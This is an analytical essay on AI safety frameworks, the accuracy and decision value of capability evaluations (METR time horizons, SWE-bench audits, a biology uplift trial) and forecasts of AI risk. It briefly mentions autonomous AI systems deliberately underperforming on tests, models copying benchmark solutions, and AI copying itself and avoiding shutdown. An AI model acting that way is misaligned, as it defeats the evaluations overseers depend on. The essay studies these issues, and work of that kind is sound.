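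OpenAI agreed to let outside organisations assess its safety cases, its safeguards and its models' capabilities. Some of these assessments could take weeks or months, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*, so they would have to start early to affect a release.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as part of a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if an evaluation found such a capability and it could not put those measures in place. Version 3.0 removed the commitment in February 2026.

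Anthropic's main reason is that the risk depends on what every leading developer does. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The cost-loss model can represent part of this argument, because the threshold depends on how much of the loss the safeguards can prevent.

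Suppose a rival is about to release a similar model without safeguards, and that 80 of the 100 lost in a disaster would be lost whatever the developer did. The developer's safeguards can then prevent a loss of only 20, so its threshold for adding them rises from 5% to 25%. At a 10% chance of danger, it releases without them. If the rival had safeguards, the developer's own would prevent a loss of 80, so its threshold would be about 6% and it would add them. Two developers in this position might both add safeguards or both release without them, depending on what each expects the other to do.

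Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay development and release in two situations, but only for models that cross the threshold for automated research. The first is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably advanced model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic would then delay as needed to match those competitors' protections. The second is when Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot yet make such a case for its own model. It remains free to pause in other circumstances, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

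Anthropic's second reason is that some of the responses it would have needed might be impossible for one company. The highest security level defined by the research organisation RAND is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, and RAND considers it "currently not possible". If a test result requires an impossible safeguard, the developer has to either stop or break its promise. Williams and Freund report a third reason, that the prospect of a costly pause gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold.

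Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund worry that the change makes the release of unacceptably risky models more likely. A pause would have required a sacrifice that showed Anthropic took the danger seriously, and they doubt that a Risk Report admitting to high risk would provoke the same reaction. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing more in return.

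They nevertheless view the change more favourably than they did at first. They had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and a footnote in the old policy already let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They would rather a company admit its constraints than retain a promise it will not honour. In their view, the policy changed mainly in its starting point. Anthropic used to start with strict requirements and could relax them if others lagged behind. It now starts with weaker requirements and tightens them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

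The argument about competitors is sound if the developer correctly estimates how much would be lost anyway, which is 80 of the 100 in the example. If the true figure were 40, the developer's own safeguards would prevent a loss of 60, its threshold would be about 8%, and it should add them. Anthropic would make this estimate itself, but if such reasoning plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, its policy requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve the Risk Report.

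OpenAI has since proposed that all leading developers prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each new capability threshold, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Part of the aim is to stop cautious companies from losing business to reckless ones. If every developer had to meet the same requirement, a company that acted on a dangerous test result would no longer be the only one at a disadvantage.

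### How much testing a regulator can require

Governments have begun to make parts of these frameworks legally binding. Laws in California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. In the European Union, the AI Act has since August 2025 required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate and mitigate possible systemic risks. The Act does not specify test scores that trigger particular safeguards. Its accompanying code of practice calls for more extensive evaluations depending on the results of lighter ones.

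A developer may have one document for legal compliance and another for its own decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets legal requirements, while its *Preparedness Framework* covers its wider approach to severe risks. The two may define catastrophic risk differently, so OpenAI can revise its own thresholds without changing what the law requires of it.

EU law also limits how much testing a regulator can demand. Under the principle of proportionality, a requirement must be suitable, necessary and balanced. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply these conditions to AI tests. Several of them work for the European Commission but write in a personal capacity.

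A suitable evaluation provides enough information about the risk. It should be realistic, relevant to the specific danger, scientifically rigorous, and able to detect meaningful changes in a model's performance. (This last property is called sensitivity, but it differs from a test's sensitivity in the release example.) An evaluation is necessary if no less burdensome evaluation is at least as informative. The burden includes money, computing power and staff time, as well as intrusions such as access to confidential parts of a model. Balancing means choosing among suitable and necessary evaluations so that the burden is not clearly excessive for what the regulator learns.

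Mougan and colleagues illustrate this with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software:

- HonestCyberEval is cheap and shows the model the code that contains the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but success is only weak evidence of danger.
- BountyBench is closer to the work of security experts and takes more effort to set up.
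- CyberGym covers the most flaws and is the most realistic, but it appears to be the most expensive.

None of the three makes the others unnecessary. A regulator could require the easier test first and a harder one only if the result was worrying.

The release example shows when testing in stages is worthwhile. Suppose a simple test costs 0.1, catches 99% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones. A demanding test costs 1, catches 98% and wrongly flags 2%, and the two tests' errors are independent.

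| Average per model | Testing | Safeguards | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple test only | 0.10 | 1.85 | 0.10 | 2.05 |
| Demanding test only | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 1.78 |
| Simple test, then the demanding one if flagged | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 1.28 |

Testing in stages has the lowest total because most models never need the demanding test. But it also has the highest expected harm, because a dangerous model avoids safeguards if either test misses it. If the loss is 1,000 instead of 100, the ranking reverses, with totals of 2.9 for the simple test alone, 3.6 for the demanding test alone and 4.0 for the two in sequence. The regulator should then require safeguards for every model that the simple test flags, unless it has a second test that misses fewer dangerous models.

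Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet an agreed way to measure how informative an evaluation is or to weigh that against its burden. The value of information could be used for the weighing. It is a stricter standard than their condition of suitability, because a test that reveals a lot about a risk has no value by this measure if it can't change a decision. But a regulator using it would have to put numbers on the probability and the loss, which the proportionality test does not require.

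### Who the tests are for

Some critics deny that current capability tests, such as Cybench for hacking and RE-Bench for machine-learning engineering, can inform any decision. They think the safety frameworks that use such results mainly make developers look responsible. Defenders reply that the benchmarks are imperfect evidence about abilities that matter for serious threats, and that harder tests are needed. They also say that they do not see AI companies as the main audience for the results, and that voluntary frameworks should not settle these questions in the long run.

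As critics argue, a benchmark score is rarely enough to decide what to do. Anthropic found that its quick biology tests were no longer reassuring once its models could pass them, and OpenAI used experts as well as benchmarks to rate Astra. But a score can help someone decide whether to pay for a better test, as it does when a regulator tests in stages.

Governments are another possible audience for evaluation results, but they may not act on them. Anthropic had hoped that models reaching its thresholds would help persuade governments and other companies to respond, but it reports that this mostly did not happen. It attributes this partly to ambiguous results and partly to a political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety.

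A result can still be worth more to a government than to the developer that produced it. Suppose a benchmark result raises the estimated probability of danger from 3% to 10%. A developer that bears only 20 of the 100 lost in a disaster still releases without safeguards, but the new estimate is high enough to justify safeguards for a government that counts the whole loss. The government gains from the result only if it can require them.

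## How accurate AI capability evaluations are and what more accuracy would buy

Whether a benchmark result should raise an estimate of danger from 3% to 10% depends on how well the benchmark measures what a model can do. The developer in the release example knows its test's error rates, but real evaluations usually produce a score without them. The score can mislead because the test has too few tasks, some tasks are faulty, the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability, or success on the test poorly predicts harm outside it. Spending more money reduces some of these errors much more than others.

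### Too few tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced a widely used measure called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a human expert needs. To estimate it, the non-profit METR has the model attempt over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR also pays professionals to do most of the same tasks and times them. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and the time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

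In January, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. METR also estimated that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, the interval covers about nine months of progress. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an estimate of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with METR's tasks.

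Using too few tasks makes a result noisy but does not push it consistently up or down, unless the model solves nearly everything and the test cannot show where its ability ends. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, cites Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimate of 12 hours and an interval of 5 to 66. The estimate was twice that of the previous leader, but Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether progress had really sped up.

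Running the same tasks more often would do little to make evaluations more accurate. METR runs each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, unlimited repeats would narrow the interval around the average score by only 4%, while doubling the number of tasks would narrow it by 29%.

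With four times as many tasks, the interval for Opus 4.5 would shrink to roughly 233 to 483 minutes (about four to eight hours). This would matter to a developer whose safeguards depended on whether the horizon exceeded ten hours, because the old interval includes ten hours and the new one doesn't. A developer with a two-hour threshold would gain almost nothing, because the original interval is already entirely above two hours.

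The interval doesn't account for some errors. When METR enlarged its task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. In March it corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for this uncertainty widens the intervals by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. METR thinks its recorded times are probably too long because the people it pays know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day. If so, the horizons are too long as well. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR measured a very small and unrepresentative group of people. Paying more people to do the tasks would reduce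 some of these errors, but testing the AI model on more tasks would not.

A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make METR's time horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, according to ErnestScribbler. But the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because the same error affects old and new models alike. METR's figures are therefore more reliable for deciding how often to repeat an evaluation than for deciding whether a model has passed a particular horizon. METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, though, which could distort the trend.

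METR has since added harder tasks. It published its latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended ones.

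### Faulty tasks

A larger test doesn't make an evaluation more accurate if many of its tasks are broken. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, was a standard measure of coding ability until OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those tasks had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

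Overly strict checks make a model look less capable than it is, while earlier exposure to the answers makes it look more capable. The audit found at least 82 tasks with faulty checks. If each of these accepted only the solution its author had in mind, a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would score at most 84%. A model that scored higher might only have memorized more of the answers.

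OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too, and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some tasks were too strict and others too vague or misleading. Another organisation had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories. The problem extends beyond programming. When Epoch AI, a research organisation, corrected its FrontierMath benchmark in June, it addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

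Suppose 30% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible to pass. A model that can solve 90% of the remaining tasks scores 63%, and a perfect model scores 70%. If a developer had promised to add safeguards at a score of 75%, no model could trigger them. Adding more tasks of the same quality would make the scores more precise, but they would still understate what models can do.

Paying experts to check the tasks reduces this error for every model tested afterwards. But OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified 18 months after publishing it, so the benefit may not last long. Auditors who check only the tasks that models often fail will also find grading that is too strict but miss tasks that models pass without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

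### Weak elicitation and the value of a pass

Elicitation means prompting a model, training it or giving it tools so that a test shows its full ability. Weak elicitation makes a model appear less capable than it is. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example from a test of whether a model could exploit a common type of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo succeeded in 5% of cases. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it succeeded in 71% of cases on the first attempt and in all of them when allowed several attempts.

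Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. A model that fails a task may later succeed with better tools, more training or a different prompt, and testers have no principled way to know when they have tried hard enough to make it succeed. A model may also pick up a missing skill from a user's examples or instructions.

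In the release example, a clear result is less informative if elicitation might have failed. Suppose that when elicitation fails, the test flags dangerous models only 10% of the time, as often as it flags harmless ones.

| Chance that elicitation fails | Sensitivity | Danger after a flag | Danger after a clear result | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 50% | 1.2% | 3.1 |
| 20% | 74% | 45% | 3.1% | 1.6 |
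| 40% | 58% | 39% | 4.9% | 0.06 |
| 60% | 42% | 32% | 6.7% | 0 |

A flag is a strong reason to add safeguards in every row. A clear result loses its value because, by the last row, the probability of danger after a clear result is still above the developer's 5% threshold. If the chance of failed elicitation is more than about 41%, the developer should add safeguards whatever the test result.

A pass can benefit the developer without proving an upper bound, as long as the chance of failed elicitation is low enough. The larger the loss from a dangerous release, the lower that chance must be. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, the test would have to catch about 96% of dangerous models to have any value. A 5% chance of failed elicitation would then make the test worthless, even if it otherwise caught every dangerous model. For the worst outcomes, Barnett and Thiergart's conclusion therefore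 holds in practice as well as in logic.

Spending more can reduce this error. METR tries different tools and settings on a small set of tasks before the main test, and checks afterwards whether the model had enough compute. But the developer cannot directly observe how much error remains. A rough guide would be how often later work has greatly increased earlier models' scores.

How thorough testers need to be also depends on the threat. To assess misuse, they only have to be better than the likely attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model. They can have an advantage if they use versions without safety training or train the model for the dangerous task, but they lose most of that advantage if the model's weights are published or stolen. Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic about evaluating AI systems that act on their own, because such a system might use abilities that no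 tester managed to elicit, or deliberately do badly on the test.

### From test performance to real harm

Even a sound, well-elicited test measures only how a model performs on that test. Language models had outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, but it was unclear whether they could help a beginner in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this question. The 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, were given 39 four-hour sessions to work on tasks that together model the production of a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters.

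Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all the tasks, in an analysis they chose after the trial, and estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter, or more than doubled it.

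Whether a larger trial is worthwhile depends on how much help would count as dangerous. The table applies the losses from the release example to this estimate, with the uncertainty modeled as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The loss of 100 occurs only if the true effect exceeds the level in the first column and the developer has not added safeguards.

| Effect that counts as dangerous | Chance that the true effect is larger | Best choice now | Value of perfect information |
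|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 77% | Add safeguards | 1.2 |
| 1.5 times | 41% | Add safeguards | 3.0 |
| 2 times | 13% | Add safeguards | 4.3 |
| 3 times | 0.9% | Release without | 0.8 |
| 5 times | 0.004% | Release without | Almost 0 |

If doubling the success rate counts as dangerous, the interval includes that level and better evidence is valuable. A second trial of the same size would be worth about 1.7, and one four times as large about 2.9. If only a fivefold increase counts as dangerous, the existing trial leaves little doubt. But more evidence may not be worth much even when the interval includes the dangerous level. If that level is 1.1 times the original success rate, the developer already has such a strong reason to add safeguards that further evidence would change its decision only 23% of the time.

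The trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, because the completion rate was much lower than the researchers had assumed when planning it (18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it). By a standard approximation, a trial would need about 870 participants to have a 90% chance of detecting that effect.

Measuring more about each participant is a cheaper way to learn from a trial. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, the completion rate was higher in the AI group. They estimated an 81–96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. This is better evidence that the models helped than the final completion rates, but it does not show that they helped more people produce a virus.

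The benchmarks overstated how much the models would help beginners in this trial. Participants often struggled to get correct answers for the more technical work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But the trial may underestimate the danger from people with more practice or better models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case.

There is a similar gap in AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On METR's tasks, Mythos Preview had by May reached a 50% success rate at task lengths of 16 hours or more. The size of the gap is only a rough estimate, because these figures cover different models and tasks, and OpenAI estimated the difficulty and success of its own tasks.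 Success on OpenAI's tasks also ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that runs finished models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such company data that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. METR accepts part of this criticism. Its tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, and it has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. Newsroom America reports that in the November update METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR staff considered none of the results useful.

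The gap probably varies with the type of danger. An attempt to break into a computer either works or doesn't, so hacking resembles METR's tasks more than choosing a research direction does. A developer could therefore be right to act on a high score in a hacking test but wait for more evidence after a high score in a biology test. Spending more on the same benchmark would not help the developer decide, because only studies of real use can show how well the benchmark predicts harm.

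### How far detection lags behind capability

A regulator wants to know how well a test measures one finished model, and also how soon a series of tests would reveal that models have become dangerous. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) built a mathematical model of the second question in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*.

Their model places every capability on a single scale of danger. It needs three inputs: how dangerous the latest AI system really is, the level at which someone wants a warning, and how good the tests are at each level of danger. A system automatically fails any test that is beyond its true ability, so there are no false alarms. The testers' estimate is the most dangerous thing they have seen the system do. If the true level is *y* and the tests detect danger at a rate *r(u)* at each level *u*, the probability that the estimate is no higher than *x*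 is:

exp(−∫ₓ^y r(u) du)

If the detection rate is a constant *k*, the estimate soon settles at about 1/*k* below the true value. Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a scale from 0 to 10, a warning level of 5, and systems that become more dangerous by one unit per step. They compare two sets of tests, one with four times the detection rate of the other. Rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results.

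| | Rate of 2 | Rate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical underestimate of the danger | 0.5 | 2 |
| Average delay in detecting the crossing, if detected | 0.5 steps | 1.5 steps |
| Chance of never detecting it | Almost 0 | Just under 10% |
| The same chance if the rate falls to 0.1 above level 6 | About 10% | About 40% |

The last row shows the damage from no longer investing in harder tests. Both sets are unchanged up to level 6, so they look as good as before until systems pass the warning level. Bova and colleagues think competition could cause this if developers pay for good tests early and then cut back as the rewards of releasing quickly increase. They recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current level of ability and tests for more serious dangers. A regulator that starts late has to spend more in less time and knows less about which dangers to test for.

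The best amount of testing minimizes the cost of the tests plus the expected loss from late detection. If the tests cover the whole scale, the average delay is about 1/*k* steps, where *k* is the detection rate. Suppose each unit of detection rate costs 25 and each step of delay causes a loss of 100. The total, 25*k* + 100/*k*, is lowest when *k* is 2, with 50 spent on tests and an expected loss of 50 from delay. If each step of delay caused a loss of 400 instead, the best rate would be 4. Four times the harm justifies only twice as much testing, because each further increase in the rate saves less time.

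Nobody has yet fitted the model to real tests, and Bova and colleagues explain that detection rates would be hard to work out from published results. The formula also treats each additional test as a new chance to detect the danger. If every test uses the same poor elicitation, adding more will reduce the delay much less than the formula predicts.

The model's most questionable assumption is that milder capabilities appear before dangerous ones. Developers hope to see these "precursor" capabilities in time to prepare. Barnett and Thiergart argue that the two may appear together, for instance if the same technical advance causes both. A regulator would then get no warning from testing for precursors, however careful or well funded the tests were.

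### What narrower intervals cost

A METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, partly because people have to check whether the model cheated. Creating the tasks can be a bigger burden, since each one needs a reliable measure of how long it takes a person. If three experts each completed a hundred 16-hour tasks, they would work 4,800 hours in total, which would cost $480,000 at an assumed $100 an hour.

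Timing the tasks takes more hours as models improve. If horizons keep doubling every 131 days, tasks near the limit of the models' ability will be about seven times as long after a year, and timing the same number of them will take about seven times as many hours. Halving the width of the interval also requires roughly four times as many tasks, so an interval half as wide a year from now would take about 28 times as many hours as the current one.

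Four times as many tasks, if enough of them were hard, might shrink the interval for Mythos Preview from 8.5–55 hours to about 12–30 hours. That would probably settle whether the model had passed a threshold of 10 or 40 hours, but not a threshold of 20 hours. The money may be better spent on improving elicitation. In the release example, reducing the chance of failed elicitation from 40% to 20% raises the value of the test from 0.06 to 1.6, which adding tasks alone cannot do.

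METR could also estimate the length of task that a model completes 99% of the time, which would be more useful to someone who needs the model to work reliably. METR says this would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects the trend at higher reliability to resemble the trends it already measures at 50% and 80%, so someone who needs only the trend may not gain much from the 99% estimate.

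Laboratory trials are even more expensive. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory, and a trial with 870 people would take about 129,000 hours at the same rate of attendance. The results appeared six months after the trial ended, too late for most release decisions. A larger trial could still be worthwhile if it showed how well benchmark scores predict how much models help people in a laboratory, since developers could also use that finding for later models.

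## What forecasts of AI progress and AI risk are worth

Benchmarks and laboratory trials test existing models, but governments and developers also have to prepare for future ones, and for that they rely on forecasts. Websites carry hundreds of forecasting questions about AI, but accurate answers to most of them would not change anyone's plans. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, has tried to measure which questions are worth asking.

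### Which answers would change a forecaster's mind

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) began with interviews of 21 experts on AI or catastrophic risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. Over about an hour, they then named earlier events, each at least 10% likely, that would change that probability a lot. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events that shows how much each one raises or lowers the chance of the final outcome.

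The researchers turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems will seriously restrict people's lives in some country, for example by keeping 5% of adults from voting or freezing the assets of 1% of the population for over a year.

Eight superforecasters rated the questions. For each one, they gave the probability that the event *c* will happen and the probability of extinction, *U*, if it does. Combined with their overall probability of extinction, these two numbers determine its probability if the event does not happen. The study's "value of information" is then:

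VOI = P(c) · D(P(U|c) ‖ P(U)) + P(not c) · D(P(U|not c) ‖ P(U))

where D(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. A question scores well if the event has a reasonable chance of happening and would change the forecaster's probability of extinction a lot. A question whose answer reveals whether extinction will happen gets the highest possible score, and the study reports every score as a percentage of that maximum.

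This measures how far beliefs are expected to move. Unlike the value of information in the release example, it does not include actions, costs or losses. Two illustrations from a companion study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), show how much the two measures can differ. Each describes a person and a question about an event that has a 20% chance of happening. The last three rows add a precaution against a loss of 100.

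| | Concerned person | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% |
| If the event happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| If it does not | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Share of the maximum information | About 5% | About 9% |
| Value if the precaution costs 2 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Value if it costs 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Value if it costs 10 | 0.76 | 0 |

If the precaution costs 5, as in the release example, both people learn something from the answer, but neither changes their decision. The concerned person buys the precaution whatever the answer, and the sceptic never does. The measure can also understate a question's value. If the precaution costs 2, the sceptic's question provides 9% of the maximum information but 28% of the value of perfect information, because the answer moves her across her threshold for buying the precaution.

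The score equals the expected improvement in the forecaster's logarithmic score, so it suits a large and varied audience better than it suits a developer that knows its own costs.

### Nine times as informative

The researchers compared 13 of their interview questions with ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction-market site. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For those due between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but it was not statistically significant.

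The most informative interview question provided 6.3% of the maximum. It was whether AI will cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response will be ineffectual. The most informative popular question provided 0.28%. It was whether OpenAI will announce by mid-2027 that it has solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence.

The comparison is biased towards the interviews. Most of the 13 questions were included because they had done well in a quick first round, and the same eight superforecasters rated them in both rounds. The researchers chose the popular questions mainly by number of users, and their writers were not trying to predict extinction. One enthusiastic rater can also greatly raise an average of eight ratings, as happened with the question about voting and frozen assets. The ratio of nine is therefore better evidence for screening the questions than for interviewing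 experts.

The screening also missed some good questions. McCaslin and colleagues included a question about AI systems making purchases on their own, which they had picked at random from the weaker half of the list. Concerned experts, who rated the questions separately, ranked it second among those due by 2030, but only four to six experts rated each question.

The measure also doesn't account for when the answer becomes known. A forecaster could learn a lot about the risk of extinction from mass deaths by 2050, but a government would want to act before then.

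The experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems restricted people's lives in the way described above than if they did not. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary wondered why, since such a scare might lead governments to take the danger seriously. The institute replied that the sample was very small, and that concerned participants in its companion study expected the risk to fall after warning events that killed many people, mostly because society would respond.

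A probability of this sort already includes a guess about what other people will do. If the estimated risk fell after a disaster because forecasters expected governments to respond, a government that relaxed on seeing the lower estimate would remove the reason for the fall. A government needs to know how high the risk would be with and without its own response.

### What a short-term forecast can settle

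The companion study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023, 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk (nine of them superforecasters) and 11 concerned experts spent eight weeks reading, arguing and making forecasts. The sceptics' median probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse that lasts a million years) by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said they changed their minds for reasons other than the collaboration, such as policymakers' growing attention to AI.

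The participants also looked for questions whose answers, mostly due by 2030, would bring the two groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation will find that AI has dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer should reduce the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

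The figure is an average over both possible answers, so one of them could reduce the disagreement by more. But the Forecasting Research Institute doubts that any single question could greatly reduce such a large disagreement on average, because the two sides would then already disagree less. Questions about AI's near-term economic effects and about many capabilities did little to explain the disagreement. This suggests that much of what people forecast about AI progress has little bearing on how likely they think a catastrophe is.

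Short-term forecasts might still show whom to trust. A policymaker who gives the two groups equal weight would put the probability of catastrophe at about 10%, and would buy a precaution that costs 5 and prevents a loss of 100. Learning which group was right would be worth 2.4 to her, because she could skip the precaution if the sceptics were right. She would skip it only if her weight on the concerned group fell from 50% to below 25%. That would take evidence about three times as likely if the sceptics are right as if the concerned group is.

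Events on which the groups nearly agree are unlikely to provide strong evidence about which group forecasts better. If the sceptics give each of several independent events a 50% chance and the concerned group gives each a 40% chance, six would have to happen in a row for the evidence to favour the sceptics by nearly four to one. In an earlier tournament run by the institute, experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term AI developments but disagreed about extinction. Even if one group's forecasts are clearly more accurate by 2030, that group might not be the better guide to 2100, and the institute treats this as an open question.

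Some decisions do not depend on who is right. One sceptic wrote that a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy, because both are far too high. At both groups' final medians, a precaution is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.12% of the loss and not worthwhile if it costs more than 20% of it, so the disagreement matters only for precautions whose cost falls between those figures.

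The 5% figure also concerns only one distant outcome. A forecast that models will soon be able to find software flaws on their own may be very useful to a developer that needs a year to build safeguards against that ability, even if it gives a policymaker almost no information about extinction.

### From a virology test to safeguards

Forecasts are easier to use when they link a test result to a risk and the risk to an action. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports an attempt to do this. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 superforecasters and other top generalists, for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. It then asked how that chance would change under various assumptions. The median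 expert answered as follows:

| Assumption | Risk for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures by AI companies to stop people from bypassing their models' restrictions, and a legal requirement for synthetic DNA sellers to screen customers and orders. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a memo on the study, adds that the package required keeping the most advanced models' weights private.

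In the influenza scenario, the safeguards remove 0.85 percentage points of risk, or at least 850 expected deaths a year. To compare this with the cost of the safeguards, a policymaker needs a dollar value for each death and an estimate of how many people an epidemic would kill. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses this method to convert capability results into dollars. It estimates that a certain level of help from AI could raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist from 0.1% to 0.6%. It equates this to about 10,000 expected deaths, or $120 billion in damages, a year.

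That works out at $12 million per death. By this measure, the safeguards in the institute's study would be worth at least $10 billion a year. But if the 10,000 deaths all come from the rise of half a percentage point, an average epidemic would kill about two million people. At that death toll, the same safeguards would be worth about $200 billion a year. This comparison is rough because the two studies cover different events, but it shows that the assumed death toll can matter more than any of the differences between the probabilities in the table.

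The virology test leads to the 1.5% estimate, but the estimated effect of safeguards comes from the influenza scenario. So a policymaker who sees a model pass the test has to assume that the safeguards would work about as well in that case.

Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. By April 2025, within months of the survey, OpenAI's o3 model had matched them. A government that planned around the forecast date would have acted at least five years late. One that planned to act when a model passed the test would have acted on time, provided that someone ran the test and the safeguards were ready. Conditional forecasts remain useful when the forecast date is badly wrong, as long as preparing does not take too long.

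After o3's result, the institute surveyed 77 forecasters for a later study by Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The forecasters' median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, well below the earlier 1.5%, even though the question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. The panel and the question had changed, so this does not prove that the original experts failed to revise their estimates as they had said they would. But it is a reason to be careful with people's predictions of how they will change their minds.

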